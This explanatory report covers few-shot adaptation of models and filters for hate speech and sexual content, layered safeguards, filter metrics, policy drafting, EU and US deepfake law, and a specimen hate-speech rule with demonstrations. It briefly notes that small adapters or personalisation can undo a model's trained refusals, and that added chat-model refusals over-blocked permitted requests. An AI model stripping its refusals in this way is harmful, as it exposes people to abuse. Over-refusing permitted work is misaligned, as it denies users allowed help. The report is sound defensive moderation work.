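# Safety filters against hate speech and sexual content in language and vision models adapted with a few examples

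## How a few examples steer a model, and where filters sit

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Some produce text, some produce images, and many now do both. Adapting one to a new task used to take thousands of labelled examples. Few-shot adaptation takes between one and a few hundred, which a user can put in the model's prompt or use for a short round of training.

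Platforms where people post and companies that offer such models prohibit hate speech and many kinds of sexual content. Their written rules about what is prohibited and allowed are called the policy. They enforce it with guardrails, which are safeguards in or around a model that prevent prohibited content. One common guardrail is the filter, a separate classifier that allows, blocks or flags an input or output. A few examples can teach a filter to catch a new category, but they can also change the model behind the filter into one its developer never tested.

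### Three routes of adaptation

The simplest way to adapt a model leaves its weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. The user writes an instruction, adds some demonstrations (each an input with the desired answer) and ends with the new input. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this method in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. They usually gave it 10 to 100 demonstrations, which was how many fitted in its prompt. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several.

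Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, write the procedure as a formula:

y = M(t, Dₖ, x)

Here M is the model, t the instruction, Dₖ the set of k demonstrations, x the new input and y the answer. When the task is filtering, y is the permitted label to which the model assigns the highest probability, for instance "toxic" or "non-toxic". M does not change. Everything specific to the task is in t and Dₖ, so deleting the demonstrations gives back the original model. The drawback is that results vary with the wording of the instruction and with the number and choice of demonstrations, as Zhang and colleagues note.

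Brief training is the second route, and it does change what the model computes. Ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight, which for a large model means storing a complete new copy for each task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way. They freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A. Where the layer used to turn an input x into W₀x, it now computes

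h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Engineers set r, the rank, very low. B starts at zero, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the original when training begins.

A 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix, the width of a 1.3-billion-parameter model in the GPT-3 family, holds 4,194,304 parameters. A rank-4 adapter for it needs 2,048 × 4 = 8,192 parameters in B and the same number in A. The total of 16,384 is about 0.4% of the full matrix. This share shrinks as models get wider. At the width of the largest GPT-3, 12,288, a rank-4 adapter is under 0.07% of the size of the matrix it modifies. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of that model's matrices, and the file they had to save for each task fell from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

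An adapter with only 0.4% of a model's parameters can change the model's behaviour about as thoroughly as retraining all of them. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million adapter parameters on RoBERTa, a smaller language model, and reached an average score of 87.2, compared with 86.4 for fine-tuning all 125 million parameters. An adapter can also change the refusals that a developer has trained into a model.

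A small adapter does not imply a small training set. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) attaches an adapter to a chat model, which chats as before when the adapter is off and scores content for harm when the adapter is on and a different output layer is used. The adapter for the largest model added about 10 million parameters to 8 billion, but it was trained on 24,672 labelled exchanges, far too many to count as "few-shot". LoRA saves memory and storage, but whether it also works from 50 examples depends on the task.

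The third route is personalisation, in which a user trains an image generator on a few pictures until it can depict a particular subject. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, did this with three to five photographs. They caption each picture with a rare string of characters followed by an ordinary noun such as "dog", then train the generator on the captioned pictures for roughly 1,000 steps, which takes about five minutes on one data-centre chip. When a prompt later includes the rare string, the generator draws that particular dog in new settings, such as on a beach or in a bucket. They tested 30 subjects, mostly objects, with some pets and other live subjects. The method does not depend on the subject being a dog, which is why personalisation is relevant to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without consent.

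### Adapted filters and adapted guarded models

Few-shot adaptation can act on either side of the safeguard, and the two cases need different remedies.

Zhang and colleagues built a filter for social-media text that users can adapt with as little as one example or one definition, either to block a new category or to stop blocking an existing one. The examples determine what the filter prohibits, so poorly chosen ones make it block or allow the wrong content. The method is the same whether the content comes from a model or from people.

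In the other case, people adapt the guarded model, whose inputs and outputs the safeguards are meant to control. For example, someone might use DreamBooth to teach an image generator a particular person's face. The filter may stay the same, but the adaptation changes what the generator can produce and which words produce it, so the results of any test the developer ran beforehand no longer describe the current system.

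Platforms wanted the adapted filter first because new kinds of harmful content appear faster than anyone can label them. In *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021), Meta said that collecting and labeling the thousands or even millions of examples needed for one new classifier takes several months. It introduced the Few-Shot Learner, a system for Facebook and Instagram that it said could adapt within weeks. The system could work from a policy description alone, from a description plus fewer than 50 demonstrations, or from a small round of training. It took in each post's text and images, along with the policy text and any demonstrations. It restated each label as a sentence, such as "This is hate speech", appended that sentence to the post, and judged whether the post supported it. Adding a category therefore required a new sentence instead of the new training set an older classifier would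 have needed.

Meta reported that this method beat other few-shot methods by 12% on average and by up to 55%, and that together with its existing classifiers the system had helped reduce the prevalence of hate speech. Both claims rest on the company's own figures, and the second does not separate the Few-Shot Learner's contribution from that of the other classifiers. The system's earlier training matters more for judging the idea. Before giving it a handful of examples, Meta had trained it on billions of generic pieces of text and then on violating and borderline posts that its staff had labelled over years. The few examples worked because of this training, so a small organisation that copies only the last step should not expect the same result. Meta also conceded that AI was a long way from reading dozens of pages of policy and enforcing them immediately. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role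 of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that by March 2026 the company was testing newer moderation tools built on large language models.

### One request, four safeguards

If someone uploads a photograph of a colleague to a well-defended image service and asks for a sexualised version, the service has four chances to stop them.

The input filter comes first. It receives the typed request and the photograph, and it can act before the service uses any computing power to generate a picture. It can also check uploads for prohibited material. OpenAI, for example, compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and runs a classifier to find uncatalogued CSAM. But an input filter runs before the generated picture exists, so it can miss harmless wording that leads to a prohibited result. It may also have no record of what a personalised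 generator has learned to associate with a rare string in the prompt.

The next layer is the guarded model's own refusals. A chat model processes the whole conversation, including the demonstrations, so it can detect an intention that no single message reveals. But its refusals depend on the same weights and prompt that few-shot adaptation changes, which makes this layer the most exposed when somebody adapts the guarded model. An image generator of the DreamBooth type lacks this layer because it turns any prompt into a picture. Services compensate by placing a language model in front of the generator to refuse requests.

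The output filter examines the finished text or image. It can catch a prohibited picture whatever wording produced it, and it still works after someone has adapted the generator, at least for content it can recognise. It cannot determine consent, because a classifier may be unable to distinguish a nude image of a consenting adult model from one fabricated of a colleague without consent. It also cannot detect what happens to the image after delivery.

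OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives figures for a stack of this kind, in which a language model checks prompts before generation and another model monitors both inputs and outputs. (OpenAI has since added a card for version 2.6.) OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce prohibited images. For sexual content, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of two new models tested, returned an acceptable image 10.4% of the time, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% ended in a prohibited image that the safeguards would have let through. For hate, the figures were 87.7%, 11.9% and 0.36%. Blocking therefore provided nearly all the protection against sexual prompts, whereas most hateful prompts produced an acceptable image. OpenAI labelled the results automatically and used a fixed set of hostile prompts, so the results don't show how often ordinary users meet prohibited images. They also apply only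 to the models and safeguards tested, which did not include a generator adapted by a user.

Adding a safety layer can increase over-blocking, the refusal or removal of content that the policy allows. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which covers an earlier image generator, compares filters alone with filters plus refusals by the chat model. The refusals raised the share of hostile tests without a prohibited output from 95.5% to 97.1%. They also cut the share of permitted requests that the system fulfilled from 94.1% to 85.6%, which means over-blocking more than doubled.

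Human review is the last safeguard. A reviewer can read the complaint from the colleague in the photograph, look at the account's history and ask whether anyone consented. The automatic layers lack this information. But reviewers are few and slow, and they usually step in after the image has been generated. Some companies are also narrowing reviewers' role. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, people write the policies, check how well the systems perform, make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts and inform the police where the law requires it. Meta hoped to hand more than 90% of review work for certain formats to AI by the end of 2026, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing a Financial Times report.

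How well this works is disputed. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures are averages, which can improve even while decisions get worse for speakers of smaller languages.

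### Counting a filter's errors

Most filters give each item a score, often between 0 and 1, and act when the score exceeds a set threshold. The usual measures of a filter's performance are based on counts of its correct and incorrect decisions at that threshold. The table shows how one filter performs at two thresholds on an invented batch of 100 posts, of which the policy prohibits 20 and allows 80.

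| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited posts flagged | 16 | 12 |
| Prohibited posts missed | 4 | 8 |
| Allowed posts flagged | 8 | 1 |
| Allowed posts passed | 72 | 79 |
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| Precision | 67% | 92% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 1.25% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Recall is the share of prohibited items that the filter catches, 16 of 20 at the lower threshold. Precision is the share of flagged items that are prohibited, here 16 of 24. The false positive rate is the share of allowed items that the filter flags, 8 of 80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

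The two columns have exactly the same F1, but the difference between them would matter to a service. At the higher threshold, the filter misses twice as many prohibited posts but wrongly flags one allowed post instead of eight. F1 alone doesn't show this difference. Another layer may still stop a prohibited post that one filter misses, so a miss is not necessarily a leak, the term for prohibited content that passes every safeguard.

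Published results show the same trade-off. Elesedy and colleagues tested filters on BeaverTails-30k, a collection of chatbot exchanges that crowdworkers had labelled for 14 kinds of harm, including hate speech and sexually explicit content. The adapter on their largest chat model caught 88% of the harmful exchanges, with a precision of 89%, and flagged 15% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3, a separate filter with 8 billion parameters, caught only 52% of the harmful exchanges, but its precision was 95% and it flagged just 3% of the harmless ones. The adapter had an advantage because it was trained on examples from the same collection. On a different test set, its false positive rate was considerably higher than Llama Guard's. Elesedy and colleagues suspected that the adapter had learned BeaverTails' low threshold for labelling an exchange unsafe.

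## Deciding what counts as hate speech and as sexual content

Every filter, including the adapter trained on BeaverTails, depends on the people who labelled its examples. Recall and precision measure agreement with a set of labels, so a filter can score well against labels that an equally careful team would have assigned differently. Someone has to write down what the filter should catch before collecting examples, in terms that two people working separately would apply the same way.

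### From a harm to a rule

A policy that prohibits "hateful or offensive content" does not give labellers a way to recognise it. Two people who accept the policy can still disagree about a joke, a quotation or a rude remark about a religion. A workable rule replaces the adjectives with things a labeller can check: whom the text is about, what it does to them, and whether the author endorses what it says.

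OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the safety-tools organisation ROOST, is for users of a model that takes a written policy as input, but its advice on drafting policies works equally well for human labellers. The guide recommends that a rule have instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and a few short examples from both sides of the boundary. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", which leave each reader to guess the exceptions. It also recommends sending ambiguous items to a human reviewer and stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

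Labellers learn most from pairs of examples that differ in one respect. In a sample policy on dangerous challenges, OpenAI allows a question about where to buy a common allergy medicine, but prohibits it when the user wants the medicine for a viral challenge. The pair shows labellers that the decision depends on the user's purpose rather than the product. A second sample policy, on spam, gives each item two labels, one for the content and one for the user's request. Hate speech needs the same two labels, because a user may paste in a hateful post and ask for help rebutting it, or paste in a harmless biography and ask for a hateful version.

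A draft rule is ready only after two people have used it on the same items without consulting each other. Raw agreement flatters them when hate speech is rare. Suppose each marks 10 of 100 posts as hateful, but only 5 posts appear on both lists. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither marked, which makes 90% agreement, although each rejects half of what the other flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

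κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.90, and the chance agreement, pₑ, is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The drafter can use the ten disputed posts to see which words of the rule to fix.

### Hate speech, insult and toxicity

Hate speech is an attack on people because of a protected characteristic. Policies usually list race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, disability, sex, gender identity and sexual orientation. They differ over others, such as age, caste and serious disease, so a drafter should name every protected characteristic instead of referring to "minorities" or "vulnerable groups". The target must be people, so calling a religion's teachings false does not count as an attack on its followers, though some writers name the religion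 when they plainly mean the followers.

What counts as an attack is easier to apply as a scale than as a single line:

| Severity | What the item does | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mentions a group without attacking it | Allow |
| 1 | Expresses contempt for a group or a demeaning stereotype about its character | Block in generated text; platforms vary for users' posts |
| 2 | Dehumanises a group, asserts its inferiority, uses a slur as an attack or calls for its exclusion | Block |
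| 3 | Threatens, urges or celebrates violence against a group | Block and escalate |

OpenAI's sample spam policy puts confidence and severity on one scale and lowers the severity by one step when an item is unclear. Doing this for hate speech would be a mistake, because an ambiguous threat would end up in the same queue as a slur. It is safer to record how severe the item would be if it were meant as hostile, and to note the uncertainty separately.

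An insult is hate speech only when it is based on a protected characteristic, such as religion or ethnicity. Calling a driver an idiot for driving badly is an ordinary insult, even if the driver belongs to a religious minority. Toxicity is a broader label for rude or aggressive language, and it only partly overlaps with hate speech. A filter that has learned to detect toxicity will therefore tend to miss a polite essay arguing that one ethnic group is naturally inferior, and to flag two friends swearing at each other over a football match, even if they are attacking nobody.

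News reporting is hard to separate from hate speech because a newspaper that quotes a politician's hateful attack prints the same words the politician used. Only the surrounding text shows whether the writer endorses the attack, so labellers and filters both need to see that text.

### Three kinds of sexual content

A filter with a single "sexual" category assigns the same label to a love scene in a novel, a fabricated nude of a colleague and a recording of child sexual abuse, although each needs a different response.

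Whether to permit lawful adult material is a product decision. A service for schools may block all of it, and a publisher of adult fiction may allow most of it. The policy's writer can describe the category by what an item shows or narrates, so a few examples can convey it reasonably well.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) differs from lawful adult material in consent, which a filter can't determine from the picture, so adding example images won't help it tell the two apart. An image generator can avoid the problem by refusing to depict any identifiable real person nude or in a sexual act unless the service has reliable proof of that person's consent. A platform that hosts other people's images can't get such proof for every upload, so it also needs a fast way for the person depicted to get an image removed.

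For CSAM, consent is irrelevant and blocking is not enough. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends fingerprint matching and a dedicated classifier, both of which OpenAI runs on uploads. The fingerprints should be perceptual hashes, which still match after a file is resized or compressed. Staff also need a plan for urgent cases and a way to report material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, or to a local hotline. OpenAI's general moderation tool has a category for sexual content involving minors, but that category covers only text, and OpenAI states that the tool does not replace dedicated detection. A home-made filter adapted with a few examples would be an even worse substitute.

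### The law in December 2026

Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has banned certain AI systems that produce CSAM or intimate material of identifiable people without their consent. The ban is in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act of 2024. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio, and consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit".

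A company breaks the ban by offering a system intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban by offering a general-purpose system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result. The safeguards suggested in the recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation, include refusal training, content filters and prompt guardrails. Selling an image generator without a working filter can therefore be unlawful in itself. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to make the prohibited material on purpose.

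The foreseeability test applies to results users can get "without requiring significant technical modification". Neither the article nor its recital specifies whether training a generator on five photographs of a colleague is such a modification. If it is, a company might escape responsibility for what its personalised models produce; otherwise, the company has to plan for personalisation when it designs its safeguards. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and will take comments until 8 January 2027, and that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

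Enforcement has started slowly. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report, nine of the ten most popular "undressing" sites in the EU were still reachable on the ban's first day, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators they need. Other EU law applies once someone shares an image. Seck and Maier (2026) note in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that the Digital Services Act already requires platforms to remove illegal content they know about, and that a directive taking effect in 2027 will make it a crime across the EU to fabricate and publish such images.

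The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), enacted on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person online without consent, including fabricated ones, which it calls digital forgeries. Consent to the making of an image does not establish consent to its publication. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publication caused harm or that the publisher intended harm, that the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting, and that what it depicts is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three when the victim is a minor.

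The Act also gave the platforms it covers until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs people to a complaints site if a platform misses the deadline.

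The two laws would classify some images differently, such as a generated nude of a real, recognisable woman standing on the Moon without a spacesuit. Under the European Union's recital, realism depends on whether the face and body are credible, however absurd the setting, so this image meets the ban's definition. The U.S. Congress defined a digital forgery as one that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not tell from an authentic image. Hardly anyone would think the Moon picture was authentic, so the Act probably doesn't cover it. Both laws also leave out material that a service may want to block. The EU recital excludes realistic pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so the ban probably leaves out many of the fake bikini pictures from the Grok chatbot that helped provoke it. The American Act concerns only visual depictions, whereas OpenAI also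 prohibits written stories that place minors in sexual situations.

Laws against possessing CSAM also limit how developers can build filters for it. According to OpenAI, US law bans possessing or creating CSAM, which makes it illegal to test a model's safeguards with such material, even if it is simulated. The EU ban allows testing only where national law recognises a defence for it, so the same evaluation could be lawful in one country and a crime in another. Nobody should collect even a few such images as demonstrations or training examples, and testers need methods that don't require holding any.

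### Hard cases

Counter-speech repeats an attack to answer it. For example, someone may quote what a stranger shouted at them on a bus and explain why it hurt. The rule should allow an author to reject, report or analyse the quotation, but not to endorse it. This exception does not cover a reply that attacks a different protected group.

Reclaimed terms are slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. Labellers often don't know who the speaker is, and a platform that guessed people's race or sexuality from their profiles would create a new harm. The item may contain clues, such as a writer using the term for themselves or greeting friends with it. Without such clues, a reviewer should see the wider conversation. A chatbot belongs to no group, so the exception for reclaimed terms can't cover what it says in its own voice. The exception can cover a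 group member's text that the chatbot is editing.

A coded expression is an ordinary word, number or symbol that a hostile community uses to refer to a group or to signal contempt. Blocking it everywhere would also affect the many people who use it innocently. A better rule requires a second sign, such as a hostile claim that makes sense only if the word refers to the group. Because codes change quickly, the list belongs in a dated appendix that staff can update without rewriting the rule.

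Some memes are harmful only when the image and caption are read together. A caption about an unpleasant smell is harmless under a photograph of a skunk but demeaning under a photograph of people from one ethnic group. A service that sends the picture to one filter and the words to another may pass both. Labellers should see the whole meme, and the examples used to adapt the model should include the same caption with a harmless picture.

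Medical and artistic nudity exposes the body without a sexual purpose. The European Union's recital allows anatomical simulations and mammograms when the patient consents, and in emergencies when the patient cannot. It also allows artistic nudes that do not realistically depict an identifiable person. The U.S. Congress exempted good-faith disclosures for medical education, diagnosis or treatment. Neither exemption applies merely because a request uses the word "medical", so a request for a "clinical" nude of a named colleague is still a request for NCII.

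A classifier estimates only how old a person looks, so it can't establish that someone who looks young is an adult. For a photograph of a real adult, a specialist reviewer may be able to check records of age and consent. A generated person has no birth date, so the reviewer can consider only their appearance and any stated age. EU law on child abuse material, which the new ban incorporates, covers sexually explicit depictions of people who appear to be children, but lets member states decide whether their criminal law applies when the person was in fact an adult. A generator should therefore block any sexual image of a person who might be a minor, even if the prompt gives an adult age. It should not block a non-sexual picture because someone in it looks young.

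### When labellers disagree

People disagree about what counts as hate speech even when given a definition. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues gave crowdworkers a written definition and about 25,000 tweets containing terms from a hate-speech lexicon. A majority of a tweet's labellers called it hate speech in 5% of cases, but all of them did in only 1.3%. So at least one labeller disagreed on about three-quarters of the tweets that a majority considered hateful.

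A short definition of hate speech may do little to help annotators agree. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2016), Ross, Rist and colleagues asked people to judge German tweets about refugees and showed a definition to only some of them. Those who saw it moved their opinions partly towards it, but they agreed with one another no better than the rest. The result doesn't show whether detailed criteria, paired examples and practice would do better, so a team should measure agreement on its own rule.

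Some disagreement about what is offensive follows a pattern. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that filters trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Labellers who were told about a tweet's dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Adding labellers who also overlook dialect would not correct this bias.

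Missed content and over-blocking harm different people, though sometimes within the same community. When a filter misses hate speech, the group under attack has to read it. When it over-blocks, it often silences members of that group who are quoting abuse, reclaiming a slur or writing in their own dialect. Missed sexual content can humiliate the person depicted, while over-blocking can cut off access to health information or someone's income.

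In *Regulating Deepfake Porn Impacts the Sex Work Industry*, Thakker (2026) expects the Take It Down Act to make platforms remove lawful adult material, as several did after FOSTA-SESTA, a 2018 law, made them liable for facilitating prostitution. Sex workers then reported losing income and online communities, and bans pushed some of them into riskier work offline. Her forecast is plausible because the Act punishes platforms that fail to remove an image but protects them when they remove a lawful one in good faith. Thakker also argues that the Act protects sex workers' likenesses poorly, since even a slight alteration changes an image's hash. That is true of exact hashes, but perceptual hashes still match an image after it is resized or compressed. Neither kind will reliably match a newly generated picture of the same person, and the Act requires platforms to look only for identical copies.

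Disagreement among labellers matters more when a filter learns from a handful of examples. Random mistakes partly cancel out in a training set of thousands, but one mistake in a set of eight affects an eighth of the evidence. Suppose a single labeller has an 80% chance of giving a borderline post the label that most labellers would choose. If that person labels eight such posts as demonstrations, the chance that all eight labels match the majority view is 0.8⁸, or 17%. If three such labellers vote independently on each post, the chance of a match rises to about 90% for one post and 42% for all eight.

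Even eight correctly labelled examples don't show why each label was chosen. If one example is a quoted slur labelled "allowed", a filter could learn that anything in quotation marks is allowed, that this slur is acceptable, or that the targeted group isn't protected. A few examples can make a clear rule more concrete, but they can't resolve a dispute that the people who wrote the rule left open.

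### A specimen rule for hate speech

The instructions require the filter to consider the whole item, including the text around a quotation and the picture beside a caption. The filter must answer "violates", "allowed" or "review" and cite the policy clause that decided the answer. It must judge a user's request separately from any content the user pasted in.

Hate speech attacks a person or group because of race, ethnicity, national origin, caste, religion, disability, serious disease, sex, gender identity or sexual orientation. Criticism of a belief, government or institution counts as an attack on people only if the author uses it as a stand-in for them.

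*Violations.* The item does any of the following because of a characteristic listed above:

- V1 (severity 3): threatens, urges or celebrates violence against people.
- V2 (severity 2): compares people to animals, disease or filth, or calls them inferior.
- V3 (severity 2): uses a slur as an attack.
- V4 (severity 2): calls for denying people rights, services or a place to live.
- V5 (severity 1): expresses contempt for a group or presents a demeaning stereotype as true.

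*Exceptions.* Allow the item if:

- E1: it reports, quotes or analyses an attack without endorsing it.
- E2: it answers an attack without attacking another protected group.
- E3: the author uses a reclaimed term for themselves or their own group, without hostility.
- E4: it insults someone for a reason unrelated to a listed characteristic. Check the harassment rule.

*Borderline items.*

- B1: A word has both a coded and an innocent meaning. If a second sign supports the hostile meaning, apply V1 to V5. If the context is missing, choose "review". Otherwise allow it.
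- B2: A slur appears in a friendly exchange, but nothing shows who is speaking. Choose "review".
- B3: A character in a story voices an attack. Allow it if the story does not endorse the attack. Choose "review" if the excerpt is too short to tell.
- B4: A caption is harmless alone but attacks the people in the picture. Apply V1 to V5 to the combined meaning.

An exception covers only the part of an item that fits it, so a new threat beside a quotation still violates V1. If several violations apply, the labeller records the highest severity. If the answer is "review", the labeller records the severity of the hostile reading and sends possible V1 items to the front of the queue. If two labellers disagree, a third decides, and the policy's owner adds the item to the examples.

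## Building a filter from a handful of labelled examples

A human labeller can use the specimen rule as it stands, but turning it into a filter requires a model, labelled posts and a way to check the result. The builder can put labelled posts in the model's prompt as demonstrations or briefly train the model on them. Either way, the builder should keep most of the posts for testing, because evaluating a filter adapted from eight examples may take hundreds.

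### Collecting and dividing the examples

The best examples come from the service where the filter will run. They include posts that users reported, that moderators removed, and that moderators checked and left up. Invented posts usually don't have the typos, links and gaps in context that make real posts hard to judge.

Random sampling won't produce enough violations. If 1% of posts are hateful, a random 500 will contain about five. The builder therefore has to look for them, for instance in user reports or by searching for particular terms, and should record how each post was found. A collection built only by searching for slurs contains no hateful posts without slurs, so testing on it will overstate how well the filter works. The builder also needs near misses, which are allowed posts that share their words or subject with prohibited ones.

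The same approach works for lawful adult text, where a passage from a sex-education leaflet can be paired with an explicit story on the same subject. It doesn't work for NCII, where the difference is consent, or for CSAM, which nobody should collect.

Before choosing any demonstrations, the builder divides the labelled posts into three parts. The pool supplies demonstrations or training data, and the development set is for comparing versions of the filter. The builder uses the test set only after settling on a version, because the best score among twenty versions tried on the same posts is partly luck. A post, its copies, its replies and other posts by its author all belong in the same part. Otherwise the filter may score well by recognising something it has already seen.

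The test set has to be much larger than the set of demonstrations. If a filter's true recall is 80%, the recall measured on n prohibited posts has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ n). With 20 prohibited posts, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the measured recall is likely to fall between 62% and 98%. With 200, it is just under 3 points, and the likely range is 74% to 86%.

### Eight demonstrations for one rule

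Clause V3 of the specimen rule prohibits using a slur as an attack. The eight posts below could serve as demonstrations for this clause. The placeholder "[slur]" stands for real terms. The builder would keep these terms in a restricted file and put them back before use, since the filter will have to process them.

| | Post | Label | Clause and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The [slur]s next door are having another barbecue. | Violates | V3: insults the neighbours with the term |
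| 2 | The idiots next door are having another barbecue. | Allowed | E4: the insult has nothing to do with a protected characteristic |
| 3 | A man on the bus called me a [slur] and nobody said a word. | Allowed | E1: reports an attack |
| 4 | A man on the bus asked me to move, so I called him a [slur]. He deserved it. | Violates | V3: the writer defends their own attack |
| 5 | Proud [slur] here. Who else is marching on Saturday? | Allowed | E3: the writer uses the term for themselves |
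| 6 | Morning, [slur]! See you at practice. | Review | B2: friendly, but nothing shows who is speaking |
| 7 | The minister called them "[slur]s" in parliament. Full speech below. | Allowed | E1: quotes without endorsing |
| 8 | The minister called them "[slur]s" in parliament. Finally, some honesty. | Violates | V3: endorses the attack |

The posts come in pairs that differ as little as possible, so crude shortcuts fail. A filter that flagged every slur would get posts 3, 5, 6 and 7 wrong. One that allowed anything in quotation marks would get post 8 wrong, and one that treated every story about a bus as a victim's report would get post 4 wrong. The real terms should refer to several different groups, or the model may apply the rule as if it protected only one.

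Eight posts still leave most of the rule without an example. None of them contains a threat or dehumanises a group without using a slur. Including the written rule in the prompt can cover some of these gaps. A builder who wants examples of all five violations will need a larger set or a separate prompt for each clause.

In their prompts, Zhang and colleagues inserted a separator between examples and allowed the model to answer only with one of the permitted labels. The model gives each label a raw score z, and the filter converts these scores into probabilities:

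p(violates) = e^z(violates) ÷ (e^z(violates) + e^z(allowed) + e^z(review))

If the raw scores are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The builder can then set a threshold on the first probability instead of always accepting the label with the highest score.

### How much a few demonstrations help

*Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (Bonagiri, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well general-purpose models detect harmful content when given a few examples of it. The study used 3,000 YouTube videos, half harmful and half harmless. "Harmful" covered six categories: misinformation, hate and harassment, addictive content, clickbait, sexual content and physical danger. In the basic test, a model received only a video's title and answered "harmful" or "harmless". The table shows accuracy, the share of videos each model labelled correctly. For the results with examples, it shows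 each model's best accuracy, reached with 12 or 14 titles in the prompt.

| Model | Title, no examples | Title, with examples | Title and caption, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama 2 13B | 69% | 71% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70% | 78% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 79% | 75% |

Adding examples raised the scores of OpenAI's two models by eight to ten points, but raised the open Llama 2's score by only two. Two older few-shot methods, which compare a new text with labelled ones without using a large language model, reached 67% to 68%. All four language models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have long overtaken them, so the gain from adding examples is more useful to a builder than the absolute scores.

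The gain was measured against labels set for each video by the majority view of crowdworkers, experts and a GPT model. The experts helped set the labels they were scored against, so the 91% accuracy that Bonagiri and colleagues report for them is not an independent ceiling. The GPT model's vote may also have tilted the labels towards the judgements of the two best-performing models, which were also GPT models.

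The comparison with commercial tools is weaker still. Perspective, a toxicity filter from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored 50%, no better than chance. Its recall was 98%, which on a balanced set implies that it also flagged about 97% of the harmless titles. Its threshold was too low for this task, and a higher one might have closed some of the gap.

Every filter also has higher precision on a test set that is half harmful than it would where harmful content is rare. Suppose GPT-4o mini's 79% applied equally to harmful and harmless videos, and only 100 videos in 10,000 were harmful. It would catch 79 of them and wrongly flag about 2,100 harmless ones.

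Bonagiri and colleagues also tried a dataset that contains only hate speech. Eight examples raised GPT-4o mini's score from 77.1% to 94.4%, a much larger gain than on video titles. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 91.6% without examples, and adding eight changed its score by less than a point in either direction. Most likely, GPT-4o mini could already recognise hate speech but applied a different threshold from the dataset's labellers, which is the kind of mismatch that examples are good at correcting. On a third dataset, of toxic comments, one table shows GPT-4o mini falling from 75% to 73% with eight examples while another shows it rising from 71% to 89%, so neither result is safe to rely on.

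### Choosing, counting and ordering demonstrations

A builder can use the same demonstrations for every post, as with the eight above, or have software pick new ones from the pool each time. The software usually looks for posts similar to the new one. A word-matching method such as BM25 counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. A semantic method turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and looks for vectors that point in similar directions. Either method can return eight posts that all resemble the new one in the same respect.

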